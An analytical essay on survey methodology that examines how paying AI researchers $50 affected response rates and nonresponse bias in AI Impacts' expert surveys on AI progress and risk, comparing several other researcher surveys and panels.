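The trial could have missed even the most favourable result AI Impacts could hope for. Suppose 30% of the unpaid respondents were strongly interested in AI risk, but nobody who responded only because of the payment was. The strongly interested share of the paid sample would then be 16%, and the trial would still have found no significant difference about a third of the time.

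The table shows how the smallest detectable difference changes with the number of respondents, again for a trait that about 30% of them have. All the response rates are assumptions.

| Comparison | Unpaid respondents | Paid respondents | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full survey period, question shown to everyone | 80 | 150 | 18 points |
| Full survey period, question shown to half | 40 | 75 | 25 points |
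| Full survey period, question shown to a quarter | 20 | 38 | 35 points |
| First days only, with response rates of 5% and 10% | 50 | 100 | 22 points |
| Whole list split into two equal groups | 803 | 1,505 | 6 points |

The second and third rows matter because ESPAI shows many questions to only some respondents. In 2023, about half answered the questions on how concerning eleven possible AI developments were, and about a quarter answered the question on the chance of human extinction within 100 years. The trial could have detected only very large differences on such questions. Nearly everyone, however, answered the question on the long-run effects of advanced AI, which included the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome.

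The last row shows that the team had enough addresses to run a large enough trial. Paying a random half of the list would have cost about $75,000 at these rates and produced about 700 fewer respondents than paying everyone. The team would have learned more about payment, but its main results would have been somewhat less precise.

A significant difference in the actual trial would also have been hard to interpret. With 80 respondents in one group and 150 in the other, the groups' shares had to differ by more than about 12 points to reach significance. If payment really changed the interested share by 5 points, the result could be significant only if chance made the difference look more than twice as large. Estimates of the marginal respondents' traits would have been very rough too, with a 95% margin of error of about 19 points either way for a trait that 30% of them had.

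### The $100 offer

Offering more than $50 may not persuade more researchers to respond. In the discussion under Grace's summary of the 2023 results, a commenter called lilly suggested paying $100. Grace replied that she had tried offering that amount "last year and if anything it lowered the response rate".

Grace didn't name the survey. She wrote the comment on January 6, 2024, so "last year" would normally mean 2023, but the published accounts of the 2023 trial say that researchers were offered either $50 or nothing. She more likely meant the 2022 round. AI Impacts says it has experimented with the size of the payment over the years, and describes Grace changing several parts of the invitation during the 2022 round.

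If the $100 offer was part of those 2022 experiments, it is weak evidence about the effect of money. Grace sent very small batches of invitations one after another, adjusting them as she went and concentrating on the versions that seemed promising. She varied the logos, affiliations and other elements, and has said that this was "not a careful scientific experiment". A batch with a $100 offer could also have differed from the others in its wording or timing. In her comment about the $100, Grace doesn't mention whether the offer was randomly assigned, how many people received it or what the response rates were.

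Small batches can also give misleading results by chance. Suppose Grace sent one batch of 100 emails with her usual offer and another with $100, and the larger payment raised the true response rate from 8.5% to 12%. The $100 batch would still get fewer replies nearly one time in five. Lilly doubted that $100 had lowered response and thought it more likely that the extra money had made little difference. She asked whether the drop was statistically significant, but nobody answered in the thread.

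That seems the safest reading. Experiments on the general public suggest that doubling a large promised payment raises response rates very little, and a $100 offer that gained only a point or so could easily have looked like a failure. A real fall in response would be harder to explain by crowding out, since a researcher insulted by $100 should be even more insulted by $50. Perhaps an unexpected email promising $100 looks more like a scam or is more likely to go to spam. But American internists responded well to a promised $100, so a payment of this size doesn't always put professionals off.

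### Fewer invitations at higher pay

Lilly proposed choosing about 4,000 researchers at random and offering each perhaps $100. She thought this could cost less than the 2023 survey and get a higher response rate. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, pointed out that 4,000 payments of $100 would total $400,000. Lilly replied that only people who answered would be paid, so even if the response rate doubled to 30%, which she thought unlikely, the payments would come to $120,000.

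Payments for the 2023 survey came to at most $139,000, enough for 1,389 answers at $100 each, or about 35% of a sample of 4,000. The total may have been lower, since AI Impacts has also given round figures of $50 each to 2,000 people, or $100,000, which would cover 1,000 answers at $100 each.

The table compares the plans. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for a result of 38%, the share of respondents in 2023 who put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. This margin accounts for the limited number of respondents but not for nonresponse bias.

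| Plan | Response rate | Respondents | Total payments | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey, $50 each | 15% | 2,778 | $139,000 | ±1.8 points |
| 4,000 invited, $100 each | 15% | 600 | $60,000 | ±3.9 points |
| 4,000 invited, $100 each | 30% | 1,200 | $120,000 | ±2.7 points |
| 4,000 invited, $100 each | 35% | 1,389 | $139,000 | ±2.6 points |

Lilly was right that the survey didn't need as many respondents, at least for its best-known results. Cutting the number from 2,778 to 1,200 would add only about one percentage point to the margin of error. Nonresponse bias could easily be a bigger problem. Christiano thought a reported figure of 40% might really be 30% or 50%.

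The smaller sample would do more damage to the rest of the survey. In 2023, each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do four of 39 tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Each task would get about 110 estimates with 1,200 respondents and about 54 with 600. The team could ask about fewer tasks, but would then lose some comparisons with earlier rounds.

The proposal also depends on $100 raising the response rate, as lilly hoped. If the rate stayed at 15%, the survey would be cheaper but just as exposed to bias. Even at 30%, it would be less biased only if the extra money mostly attracted researchers whose views were missing from the $50 sample.

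Christiano didn't think the cost of the existing survey was a problem, given how often people cite its results in policy debates. But he agreed that paying a smaller group more could be a good way to measure nonresponse bias. AI Impacts later said it could still run a similar test by paying some respondents "much more than $50" and estimating the effect.

The team could run such a test without shrinking the survey by offering $200 to 2,000 randomly chosen authors and $50 to everyone else. If 25% of the first group and 15% of the second answered, the survey would have about 500 respondents at $200 and 2,700 at $50. The comparison could detect a difference of about 6 percentage points in a trait that 30% of respondents have, a third of the smallest difference the 2023 trial could have detected under the earlier assumptions. The $200 payments would total $100,000. If the higher offer brought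 in no more people, though, the team would learn almost nothing about those who had refused $50.

A cheaper option would be to leave 3,000 randomly chosen authors unpaid for the whole survey and offer everyone else $50. If 8% of the unpaid group and 15% of the paid group responded, this could detect a difference of about 9 points. The survey would lose about 210 respondents, but the team would save $22,500 in payments. This option would also test the $50 reward that ESPAI actually uses, whereas the $200 offer would test whether a larger reward could attract people who don't respond to $50.

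## AI researcher surveys compared by what they paid

AI Impacts assigned payment at random only in the 2023 trial. Other teams have also surveyed AI researchers, some offering money and some offering nothing. Their surveys differ in many ways besides payment, so it is hard to attribute any pattern across them to payment.

Some survey reports don't give the size of the reward. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) mentions only "a financial reward" for completing the first ESPAI round, a 12-minute questionnaire. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) doesn't mention a reward, although Grace's later remark about trying $100 suggests that she offered some people money that year.

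Between those two rounds, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and gave one respondent in ten a $250 gift card by lottery. The reward averaged $25 per respondent, and the questionnaire took a median of 17 minutes.

Two more teams surveyed AI researchers within weeks of each other in 2024. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, gave respondents a $50 voucher for answering questions about whether AI could have experiences such as pleasure and pain. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, did not pay respondents.

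The table's last two columns give median answers to two ESPAI questions. One asks for the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI will be "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. The other asks for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Survey | Authors invited | Reward | Responses | Median, "extremely bad" | Median, extinction or similar |
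|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2015 | Money, amount not stated | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 5% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2018, plus some from 2015 | One-in-ten chance of $250 | 524 of 3,030 (17%) | 2% | – |
| ESPAI 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | Not stated | 738 of about 4,271 (17%) | 5% | 5% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Six venues, 2022 | $50 | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | 5% | 5% |
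| Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024 | Six venues, 2022 | $50 | 582 of 9,407 (6%) | – | – |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | AI papers on the preprint site arXiv, 2020–2024 | None | 7,595 of 99,516 (8%) | – | – |
| ESPAI 2024 | Six venues, 2023 | Probably $50 | 2,052 of 19,874 (10%) | – | 10% |

Payment raised the response rate in the 2023 trial, which is much better evidence about the effect of money than the comparison in the table. Something other than payment must therefore explain why the unpaid survey in the table had a higher response rate than one that paid $50, and why a lottery worth $25 on average did better than a guaranteed $50.

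### Counting the responses

Part of the problem is that the teams count responses differently. AI Impacts compares the 15% response rate of its 2023 survey with 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues, who report their own rate as 7.6%. Of the 99,516 people on their list, 7,595 (7.6%) started the questionnaire and 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. The team analysed only the 4,260 (4.3%) who finished it and ticked "yes" on the consent form.

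AI Impacts' comparison of 15% with 4% implies that the paid survey did nearly four times as well as the unpaid one, but this exaggerates the difference because ESPAI's 15% includes anyone who answered at least one question. About 14% of the people ESPAI contacted in 2023 reached the end of the survey, 2.7 times the 5.3% who finished the unpaid one. About 18% opened the paid questionnaire and 7.6% opened the unpaid one, a ratio of 2.3.

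Excluding failed emails makes the gap a little smaller again. ESPAI's 2023 rate already leaves out the 8% of addresses that didn't work, but O'Donovan and colleagues divide by their whole list, which goes back to papers from 2020. Of the emails Dreksler and colleagues sent to authors who had published in 2022, 11% bounced. If 11% of the unpaid survey's invitations also failed, 6.0% of the people it reached finished it.

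### Two surveys that paid $50

ESPAI 2023 and the survey by Dreksler and colleagues are the most useful pair in the table to compare, because both teams contacted researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2022, and both paid $50. They also counted respondents in nearly the same way, including anyone who got past the first question. But ESPAI's response rate was 15% in October 2023, while the other survey's was 6.2% seven months later.

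The later questionnaire was longer, taking respondents a median of 30 minutes compared with 16 for ESPAI, so the same $50 came to about $100 an hour instead of nearly $190. (The 30 minutes includes any time respondents spent away from an open questionnaire.) The extra length can explain a lower response rate only if people had some idea of it before they started.

The researchers Dreksler and colleagues contacted had probably also heard from ESPAI the previous autumn, some of them six times, counting the announcement and reminders. Those who had just answered one survey about the future of AI might not have wanted to answer a second, even for another $50.

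Reminders may affect response rates as much as the contact list or the reward. They roughly doubled the response rate in ESPAI's 2022 round, so two teams that used the same list and reward could get very different response rates if one sent more reminders.

The survey's subject is less likely to explain why so few people opened it, because Dreksler and colleagues told people only that it was related to AI, much as ESPAI did. The questions about consciousness may have put some people off once they saw them, since 86% of respondents finished, compared with 95% in ESPAI. But even if all respondents had finished, the response rate would have been 6.2%.

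None of this shows which difference mattered most, but two surveys that pay the same can still differ by 9 percentage points, more than the 7-point effect of payment assumed in the earlier calculations about the 2023 trial.

Dreksler and colleagues had 502 people finish their survey out of 9,407 who received the invitation, a completion rate of 5.3%. O'Donovan and colleagues got the same rate a few weeks later without paying anyone.

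The $50 may still have raised the response rate. Many people on the arXiv list did not publish at selective AI conferences, and some were social scientists or researchers applying AI in other fields. They may have been more willing to respond because they get fewer such requests or were more pleased to be asked. We also don't know how many conference authors would have spent half an hour on a survey about machine consciousness without payment, and it may have been fewer than the 5.3% who responded, perhaps 3%.

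A survey team has more reason to pay if its questionnaire is long or it is contacting busy people, and both of those lower the response rate. Surveys with higher payments could therefore have lower response rates, even if every payment raised the response rate of the survey that offered it.

Seven surveys are too few to isolate the effect of payment with a regression, which estimates the effect of each difference while holding the others constant. The surveys differ in year, list, topic, sender, length, number of reminders and reward. With as many explanatory variables as surveys, a regression could fit the response rates perfectly whether or not payment affected them.

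The 2022 round nearly allowed a fairer comparison. AI Impacts randomly divided all the authors on that year's list between its own survey and another team's. If the two teams had sent the same questionnaire and offered different rewards, they would have had a payment experiment with thousands of people in each group.

### The 2024 round of ESPAI

The latest ESPAI round kept the same six venues and most of the same questions, but fewer people answered. According to Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. If that list includes addresses that failed, the comparable 2023 rate is 14%, so the rate fell by about a quarter in 14 months.

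The fall doesn't seem to be due to a smaller reward. Portfolio's account doesn't mention payment, but AI Impacts gave round figures of $50 each to 2,000 people in an FAQ it published after the fieldwork and before the results. Those figures fit the 2,052 people who answered in 2024 better than the 2,778 who answered in 2023. But the FAQ mostly discusses the 2023 round, so $50 is only a reasonable guess for 2024.

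The team later removed 472 of the respondents, or 23%, because it had invited them by mistake, which makes the response rate among the intended researchers harder to estimate. That rate was also about 10% if the mistaken invitees were as likely to answer as everyone else, nearly 13% if they were half as likely, and about 9% if they were twice as likely.

A promised $50 also gives ineligible people a reason to answer, so survey teams have to catch them by checking their lists. If the ineligible respondents collected the reward, about $23,600 of the budget went on answers that the team then threw away.

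In 2024, AI Impacts also added a link for people to explain why they didn't want to take part, but only 12 used it. Two of them objected to what they thought such research would lead to, including more advocacy for slowing AI down and more attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". That is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 48%, and people who explain a refusal may not be typical of those who refuse. A $50 payment seems unlikely to persuade someone who objects to the survey itself. It might work better on people who say they have no time, though AI Impacts points out that some of them might have found the time if they had been more worried about AI.

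Four respondents named Katja Grace, who was behind the survey, in their written answers, and two of them said they were familiar with her. Others may have recognised her without saying so.

### Differences in opinion

If payment brings in researchers who are less interested in AI risk, paid surveys should report less concern, other things being equal. Some of ESPAI's results seem to fit this very well. The average probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 9% in 2016 and 2023, the two rounds with a documented reward, and 14% in 2022. The share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, too large a fall to be explained by chance.

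But Grace seems to have offered money in 2022 as well, and if so the pattern disappears. By late 2023, ChatGPT had also come out and AI safety had become a subject of public argument. The added venues probably mattered less, since Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new and old venues had similar opinions. The median answer to the extinction question was 5% in both 2022 and 2023.

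In 2024, by contrast, the median answer to the extinction question doubled, from 5% to 10%, while the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Medians can jump because people favour round numbers. When Portfolio's figures for the three versions of the question are combined, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, so the median only just reaches 10%. The answers also varied widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

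If AI Impacts paid $50 both times, a change in payment can't explain the increase. The published averages fit two other explanations. Researchers may have become more worried. Their forecast of when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people also moved from 2047 to 2042. Or, since response fell, the less worried researchers may have stopped answering.

Wording alone can produce differences of this size. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the extinction question. The median was 5% for the version about "future AI advances" and 10% for the one about "human inability to control" AI, though the second describes a narrower danger. Both groups came from the same list and answered for the same $50.

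The 2% median in the 2019 lottery survey is weak evidence that a lottery attracts less worried researchers. AI Impacts, which reports that figure, describes the question behind it as similar but not identical to its own, and notes that Zhang and colleagues changed many other questions.

Opinions on safety research have been steadier. The share of ESPAI respondents who said society should prioritise it "more" or "much more" than it does now was 49% in 2016, 69% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Zhang and colleagues found 68% in 2019. Since then the reward has gone from a lottery to a guaranteed $50 and response rates have fallen from 17% to 10%, but the share has risen by only 4 points. Payment could still have had a large effect on the answers if changes in the field happened to cancel it out each time, but that seems unlikely.

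In O'Donovan and colleagues' unpaid survey, only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the paid ESPAI 2024 survey, half the respondents gave extinction or something similar a chance of at least 10%. The two questions measure different things, so this gap doesn't show that payment attracts worried researchers, which would be the reverse of what ESPAI's organisers hope for.

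How likely researchers think a catastrophe is and what worries them most are different questions. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. When asked in a similar way, ESPAI's respondents seem to have similar priorities to those in the unpaid survey. In 2024, 83% of ESPAI's respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a very powerful AI with badly set goals. In the unpaid survey, more people named misinformation (9%) than existential risk, and the most common worries were malicious use (11%) and misuse (10%).

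O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities, as ESPAI does, hides their uncertainty and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. Much of the apparent disagreement between the surveys comes from differences in their questions.

### Standing panels

Another approach is to survey the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes one such panel, LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each month, LEAP surveys the general public and experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists.

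In a panel like this, the organisers determine much of who responds when they choose whom to invite. They usually pay members too, since answering every month is more like a small job than a favour. They have to pay enough for people to join and then to stay, and the people willing to join may not be the ones willing to stay. A senior researcher, for example, might accept an invitation to a distinguished panel but lose patience after a few questionnaires.

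A panel's response rate isn't comparable with the rates in the table, because it leaves out people who declined to join. Suppose 40% of the experts approached agree to join, and 85% of members answer in a given month. The organisers could truthfully report a response rate of 85%, but they would have answers from only 34% of the people they first approached.

Dropout can also slowly change a panel's makeup. For example, a panel might start with equal numbers of members who are strongly interested in AI risk and members who aren't. If 1% of the interested members and 4% of the others leave each month, the interested members will make up 59% of the panel after a year. Paying for every completed survey could slow this change if the money matters more to the members who are getting bored.

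One advantage of panels is that organisers have earlier answers from anyone who leaves, so they can check whether the leavers held different opinions from those who stayed. They have no such answers from people who refused to join.

LEAP's results also show that the mix of people matters much more for some questions than for others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In a survey that began in April 2026, respondents predicted when AI would manage software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Respondents also predicted how long a task AI would manage by the end of 2026, and all three medians were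 between 3 and 3.5 hours. Changing the proportions of the three groups could move the first forecast by years but would barely affect the second.

One LEAP question asked members what share of LEAP panelists would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress, so the right answer will depend partly on which members are still on the panel then. The average expert said 23%. According to a commenter in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute changed the wording of its report after critics objected that this was not the same as a 23% probability of rapid progress.

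## Whether the paid AI sample still leans toward people interested in AI risk

If the $50 reward offset self-selection in 2023, the sample should include many researchers with no special interest in AI risk. Nobody knows how interested the nonrespondents were, so most of the evidence comes from what respondents said about themselves. When Grace and colleagues asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", and only 7.6% chose it for a similar question about when such machines will arrive. Grace and colleagues think these answers rule out a sample made up largely of people who see the future of AI as an ideological issue.

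AI Impacts also notes that respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, the same as the whole sample. So the 5% median doesn't depend on the most interested respondents.

Both arguments are about how far the paid sample still leans toward people interested in AI risk. Neither can show what effect payment had, because the team ended up offering $50 to everyone.

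### How many respondents were interested

The first argument depends on who counts as interested. Grace and colleagues also count 1,113 people who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal", which is at least 40% of the 2,778 respondents. The questionnaire described what each answer meant, which helps in deciding whom to include.

| Answer | Description in the questionnaire | Share of respondents |
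|---|---|---|
| Very little | "I can't remember thinking about this" | At least 22%, with "a little" |
| A little | "It has come up in conversation a few times" | (included above) |
| A moderate amount | "I read something about it now and again" | At most 38% |
| A lot | "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic" | About 30% |
| A great deal | "This has been a particular interest of mine" | 10% |

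(Some shares are limits or estimates because a few respondents may have skipped the question.)

AI Impacts uses the 10.3% figure as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on AI safety, which seems reasonable. But researchers who don't work on AI safety might well be keener than their colleagues to answer if they have thought about AI risk enough to have views to share.

The 10% and 40% figures can't establish whether interested researchers are overrepresented, because nobody knows what share of the field they make up. Suppose researchers who had thought "a great deal" were three times as likely to respond as everyone else. They would then make up 3.7% of the field, compared with 10.3% of respondents. If the same were true of the broader group, it would make up 18% of the field, compared with 40% of respondents.

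The 10.3% who had thought "a great deal" can have moved the results only so far. Of all respondents, 38% put at least a 10% chance on an "extremely bad" outcome from advanced AI. Even if that 38% included everyone who had thought "a great deal", removing those people from the sample would lower the figure only to 31%. The same calculation gives no reassuring limit for the broader group, so its effect depends on how differently its members answered.

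### A table with a probable error

Grace and colleagues compare the two groups' answers in one table, but its figures conflict with the rest of the paper. The first two rows below give the percentages from that table, and the last two give the groups' medians from another table in the same appendix.

| | Thought "very little" or "a little" | Thought "a lot" or "a great deal" |
|---|---|---|
| Gave more than 10% to an extremely good outcome | 68% | 41% |
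| Gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome | 34% | 71% |
| Median for an extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |
| Median for an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |

A median of 5% means that at least half the group answered 5% or less, so 71% of the group can't have answered more than 10%. The figures for good outcomes are also inconsistent. If the median in the right-hand column is 15%, at least half of that group must have answered more than 10%, but the table lists only 41%.

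The 71% also conflicts with the result for the whole sample. About 1,020 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If the printed percentages were right, about 1,000 of them would be in these two groups, leaving about 20 among the roughly 970 people who had thought about the subject a moderate amount. That is 2%, which is hard to believe when the percentages for the other two groups are far higher.

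The most likely explanation is that the 41% and the 71% were swapped, and that "more than 10%" should read "at least 10%". With both changes, all four percentages fit the medians. Among people who had thought a moderate amount, the share who gave at least 10% becomes 37%, between the 34% for those who had thought less and the 41% for those who had thought more. AI Impacts also says that people who had thought more gave "similar and somewhat higher numbers", which fits 41% against 34% much better than 71% against 34%.

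The preprint by Grace and colleagues has the same percentages and medians, so it doesn't settle the matter. The anonymized responses are public, and anyone who wants to quote the table, including its count of 1,113, should first recalculate the figures from those responses.

The correction greatly reduces how much self-selection by interest could affect the results. With the printed figures, replacing 10 in every 100 respondents who had thought little with people who had thought a lot would raise the share of worried answers by nearly 4 percentage points. With the corrected figures, it would rise by less than 1 point. Even if the whole field answered like the respondents who had thought little, the survey's 38% would fall only to 34%.

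This supports AI Impacts, but the calculation assumes that, among people who had thought little, respondents and nonrespondents hold the same views. The survey can't test that assumption.

### What a 5% median can hide

AI Impacts' second argument is about the median, which often stays the same when other parts of the results change, because many people give the same round number. On the "extremely bad" question, about 42% of respondents answered below 5%, 20% answered between 5% and just under 10%, and 38% answered 10% or more. If respondents are ordered by their answers, the midpoint falls among those who said 5%, and it can shift somewhat toward the lower answers while the median stays at 5%.

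The table shows what researchers across the field might think if the survey over-recruited those who answered 10% or more. This assumes everyone else was equally likely to respond.

| How likely the worried were to respond, compared with others | Median in the field | Share of the field giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 5% | 38% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 5% | 29% |
| Twice as likely | Below 5% | 23% |
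| Three times as likely | Below 5% | 17% |

The median stays at 5% until worried researchers are about 1.7 times as likely to respond as the others. At that ratio, the true share giving 10% or more would be 26%, and the survey would overstate it by 12 points even though its median was correct.

The mean is more sensitive than the median to the highest answers. The mean answer to the "extremely bad" question was 9%, and one respondent in ten gave 25% or more. If those people averaged 40% and were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true mean would be about 7.4%, and the median would still be 5%. Answers to the extinction questions are even more lopsided, with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% on the version most people saw.

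AI Impacts uses this stability to account for people who dropped out. In the worst case it considers, the least worried 5% of respondents left before the end and another 5% skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%. This reasoning works well when only a tenth of the answers are missing, but 85% of the people contacted gave no answers.

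The comparison with people who had thought little about the subject is good evidence that the typical respondent would put the chance of extinction or something similar at about 5% even without the enthusiasts. It is weaker evidence for the more widely quoted claim that 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the question, see at least a 10% chance. The median answer on the extinction questions also differed between the groups, at 9% for those who had thought more and 5% for those who had thought less.

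Even among people who have thought little about a subject, attitudes toward it can affect who answers a survey. AI Impacts argues that someone is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of a topic they have barely considered. That seems right for most people. But some researchers who have given superintelligent machines little thought may feel vaguely uneasy about where AI is going and be curious about a survey on its future, while others may think the subject is silly and delete the email.

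Suppose that 40% of the researchers who had thought little were uneasy and would answer 5%, and the other 60% were dismissive and would answer 1%. The group's true median would be 1%. If the uneasy ones were twice as likely to respond, they would make up 57% of the group's respondents, and the measured median would be 5%.

Payment should make the sample less likely to lean toward people interested in AI risk, because someone who finds the subject silly might still answer for $50. AI Impacts' argument is therefore more convincing for a paid survey than for an unpaid one, though how much more depends on how many dismissive researchers the money brought in.

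### Who was underrepresented despite the offer

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. The table lists the groups that were less likely to respond, with rough response rates calculated from the published ratios and the overall response rate of 15%.

| Group | Published comparison | Approximate response rate | How the group's answers differed |
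|---|---|---|---|
| Industry staff | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% | Same 5% medians on risk as academics |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% | Less extreme expectations, good or bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the base rate | 10% | Almost none on extremely bad outcomes |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the base rate | 13% | Higher median for extinction, 10% instead of 5% |

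The preprint gives the industry figure as 61% of the base rate, which changes the response rate by less than a percentage point. Only about one author in ten was a woman, so the figure for women is based on a few dozen people and could partly be due to chance.

The shortage of industry staff and highly cited authors fits the idea that $50 appeals most to juniors and academics, who usually earn less. But senior people and company employees may ignore unpaid surveys too, because they are busy or their employers dislike them answering. The team would need the same comparison for people it never paid before it could attribute the pattern to payment. If industry staff were also 61% as common among unpaid respondents, payment would not have changed their share. If they were 90% as common, payment would have made the sample less balanced.

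The shortage of senior people probably had little effect on the answers about risk. Among all respondents, 57.8% put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59.0% of those with over 1,000 citations and 56.3% of those with over 10,000. The share fell further with time in the field, to 51.4% among people with at least ten years and 48.0% among those with at least twenty.

Even if people with ten years or more in the field were half as likely to respond as others, the 57.8% figure would change little. If they made up 20% of respondents, they would really be about 33% of the field, and correcting the balance would lower the figure to about 56.7%. This rough calculation assumes that the senior people who responded think like the ones who didn't.

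People in Asia were underrepresented, which probably made the results show less concern about AI. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a higher median probability of extinction, and they expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. AI Impacts points out that this bias is the opposite of the one critics worry about. People who studied in Asia may now work elsewhere, though, so the group with the lower response rate and the group with the different opinions only partly overlap.

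Payment rules could have contributed to the shortage. According to AI Impacts, the outside payment company decided what to offer each person based on the country of their IP address, which left some people with only the charity option. Grace and colleagues add that the company did not allow some participants to receive any reward.

These limits could matter. If a third of authors in Asia could only donate the money and 8% of them responded, while the rest responded at 15%, the response rate for Asia would be 12.7%, almost exactly 84% of the overall rate. The one-third share and the 8% rate are guesses, and the published accounts don't list the restricted countries or give their response rates. A future survey could check this by comparing response rates in countries in the same region with different payment options.

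### The argument over payment and the 15% response

In the discussion under Grace's summary of the results, lilly thought a 15% response rate left too much room for bias, while Christiano thought the bias was probably modest, partly because of the payment.

Some arithmetic supports lilly. If 38% of the 15% who responded gave a chance of 10% or more, those people make up about 6% of everyone contacted. The other 85% could hold any opinion, so in principle the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. At the 60% response rate that medical journals expect, the range would be 23% to 63%. Paying people narrows this range only as far as it raises the response rate.

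She also thought the payment made ESPAI's 15% response rate less impressive. Few other large surveys pay nearly as well, so comparing its rate with theirs makes it look better than it is. She expected respondents to earn less than nonrespondents, and therefore to be younger and more often academics. She also expected them to be more familiar with earlier AI Impacts surveys. The comparison by Grace and colleagues supports her expectation about academics and, roughly, the one about seniority.

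Christiano asked in reply how large the bias could plausibly be. The range from 6% to 91% covers every possible result, and reaching either end would require all of the roughly 15,700 nonrespondents to fall on the same side of the line. A large bias would require worried researchers to be much more likely to respond, and he couldn't see why they would be when the invitation only mentioned progress in AI. The largest demographic differences were about 1.5 to 1, and he thought that was a reasonable guess for opinions too.

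He added that even a twofold effect would imply a serious "piranha problem". Statisticians use this term for the idea that many large effects on the same outcome can't easily coexist, because they would interfere with one another. If something as indirect as a person's views on AI risk could double their chance of responding, dozens of other traits ought to have equally large effects.

That argument works well against very large effects but less well against moderate ones. When the German researchers told website owners that a survey was about people like them, the response rate was 1.6 times as high as for a duller topic. ESPAI's invitation was much vaguer, which should weaken the effect. But a ratio of 1.5 would turn a true 29% into a reported 38%, so Christiano's guess allows for a noticeable bias. He accepted this, and thought an error of that size was no worse than the survey's other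 sources of error.

If Christiano is right that paying people leaves less room for their opinions to affect whether they respond, a 15% response rate with good pay should give a less skewed sample than the same rate without pay. In that case, lilly's point that ESPAI paid unusually well can count in the survey's favour.

If payment raised the response rate from 8% to 15%, as assumed earlier, about half the paid sample would have answered anyway, and those people are as self-selected as before. So even if everyone the money attracted was perfectly typical of the field, payment would have cut the bias by only about half.

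AI Impacts also replies to lilly by pointing to how few people dropped out. If researchers disliked questions about catastrophe enough to avoid the survey, more of them should have left when they saw those questions. But nearly everyone who answered a question reached the end. The people who left without answering any could see only the first three pages, and extinction didn't come up until the third.

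But the payment weakens this evidence. People who started the survey for $50 might have finished it even if they found the questions silly and would have avoided an unpaid survey on the same subject. A low dropout rate is also limited evidence of why other people never started.

Dropout could have affected the previous round more. In 2022, only 73% of respondents finished the survey, and 559 of the 738 answered the "extremely bad" question. Of those 559, 48% put the chance at 10% or more. If all 738 had been due to see the question and everyone who didn't answer it would have put the chance below 10%, the figure for all respondents would have been 36%, close to the 38% in 2023. That assumption is extreme, and AI Impacts changed the order of some questions between the two rounds. Still, part of the apparent fall in concern could have come from more people finishing the survey.

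Lilly's belief that many researchers are unconcerned came partly from talking to two friends who were computer science professors, one of whom said the survey didn't match what colleagues thought. Grace asked why these conversations would be a less biased source than the survey, and Christiano said his own impression of academic opinion broadly agreed with the survey. Neither impression is strong evidence, since a person's friends and colleagues are a less random sample of researchers than AI Impacts' mailing list.

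Another commenter, Joshua Blake, suggested weighting the answers to correct for who responded, though he expected this to change little. He also regretted that the team hadn't asked respondents how much work they had done on AI safety. That would have been a more concrete measure of interest than how much thought they remembered giving the subject. The team has already checked the citations of 589 nonrespondents, and could also compare how many of them and how many respondents had published on AI safety.

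Christiano thought nonresponse was less of a problem for comparisons between questions, such as which tasks AI will manage first or which dangers deserve most concern. If the survey attracts slightly too many worried people, most of the dangers should look somewhat worse, but their order may hardly change. He said the same about changes over time. But comparisons over time only work if each round attracts the same kinds of people, and changing the payment could change who responds.
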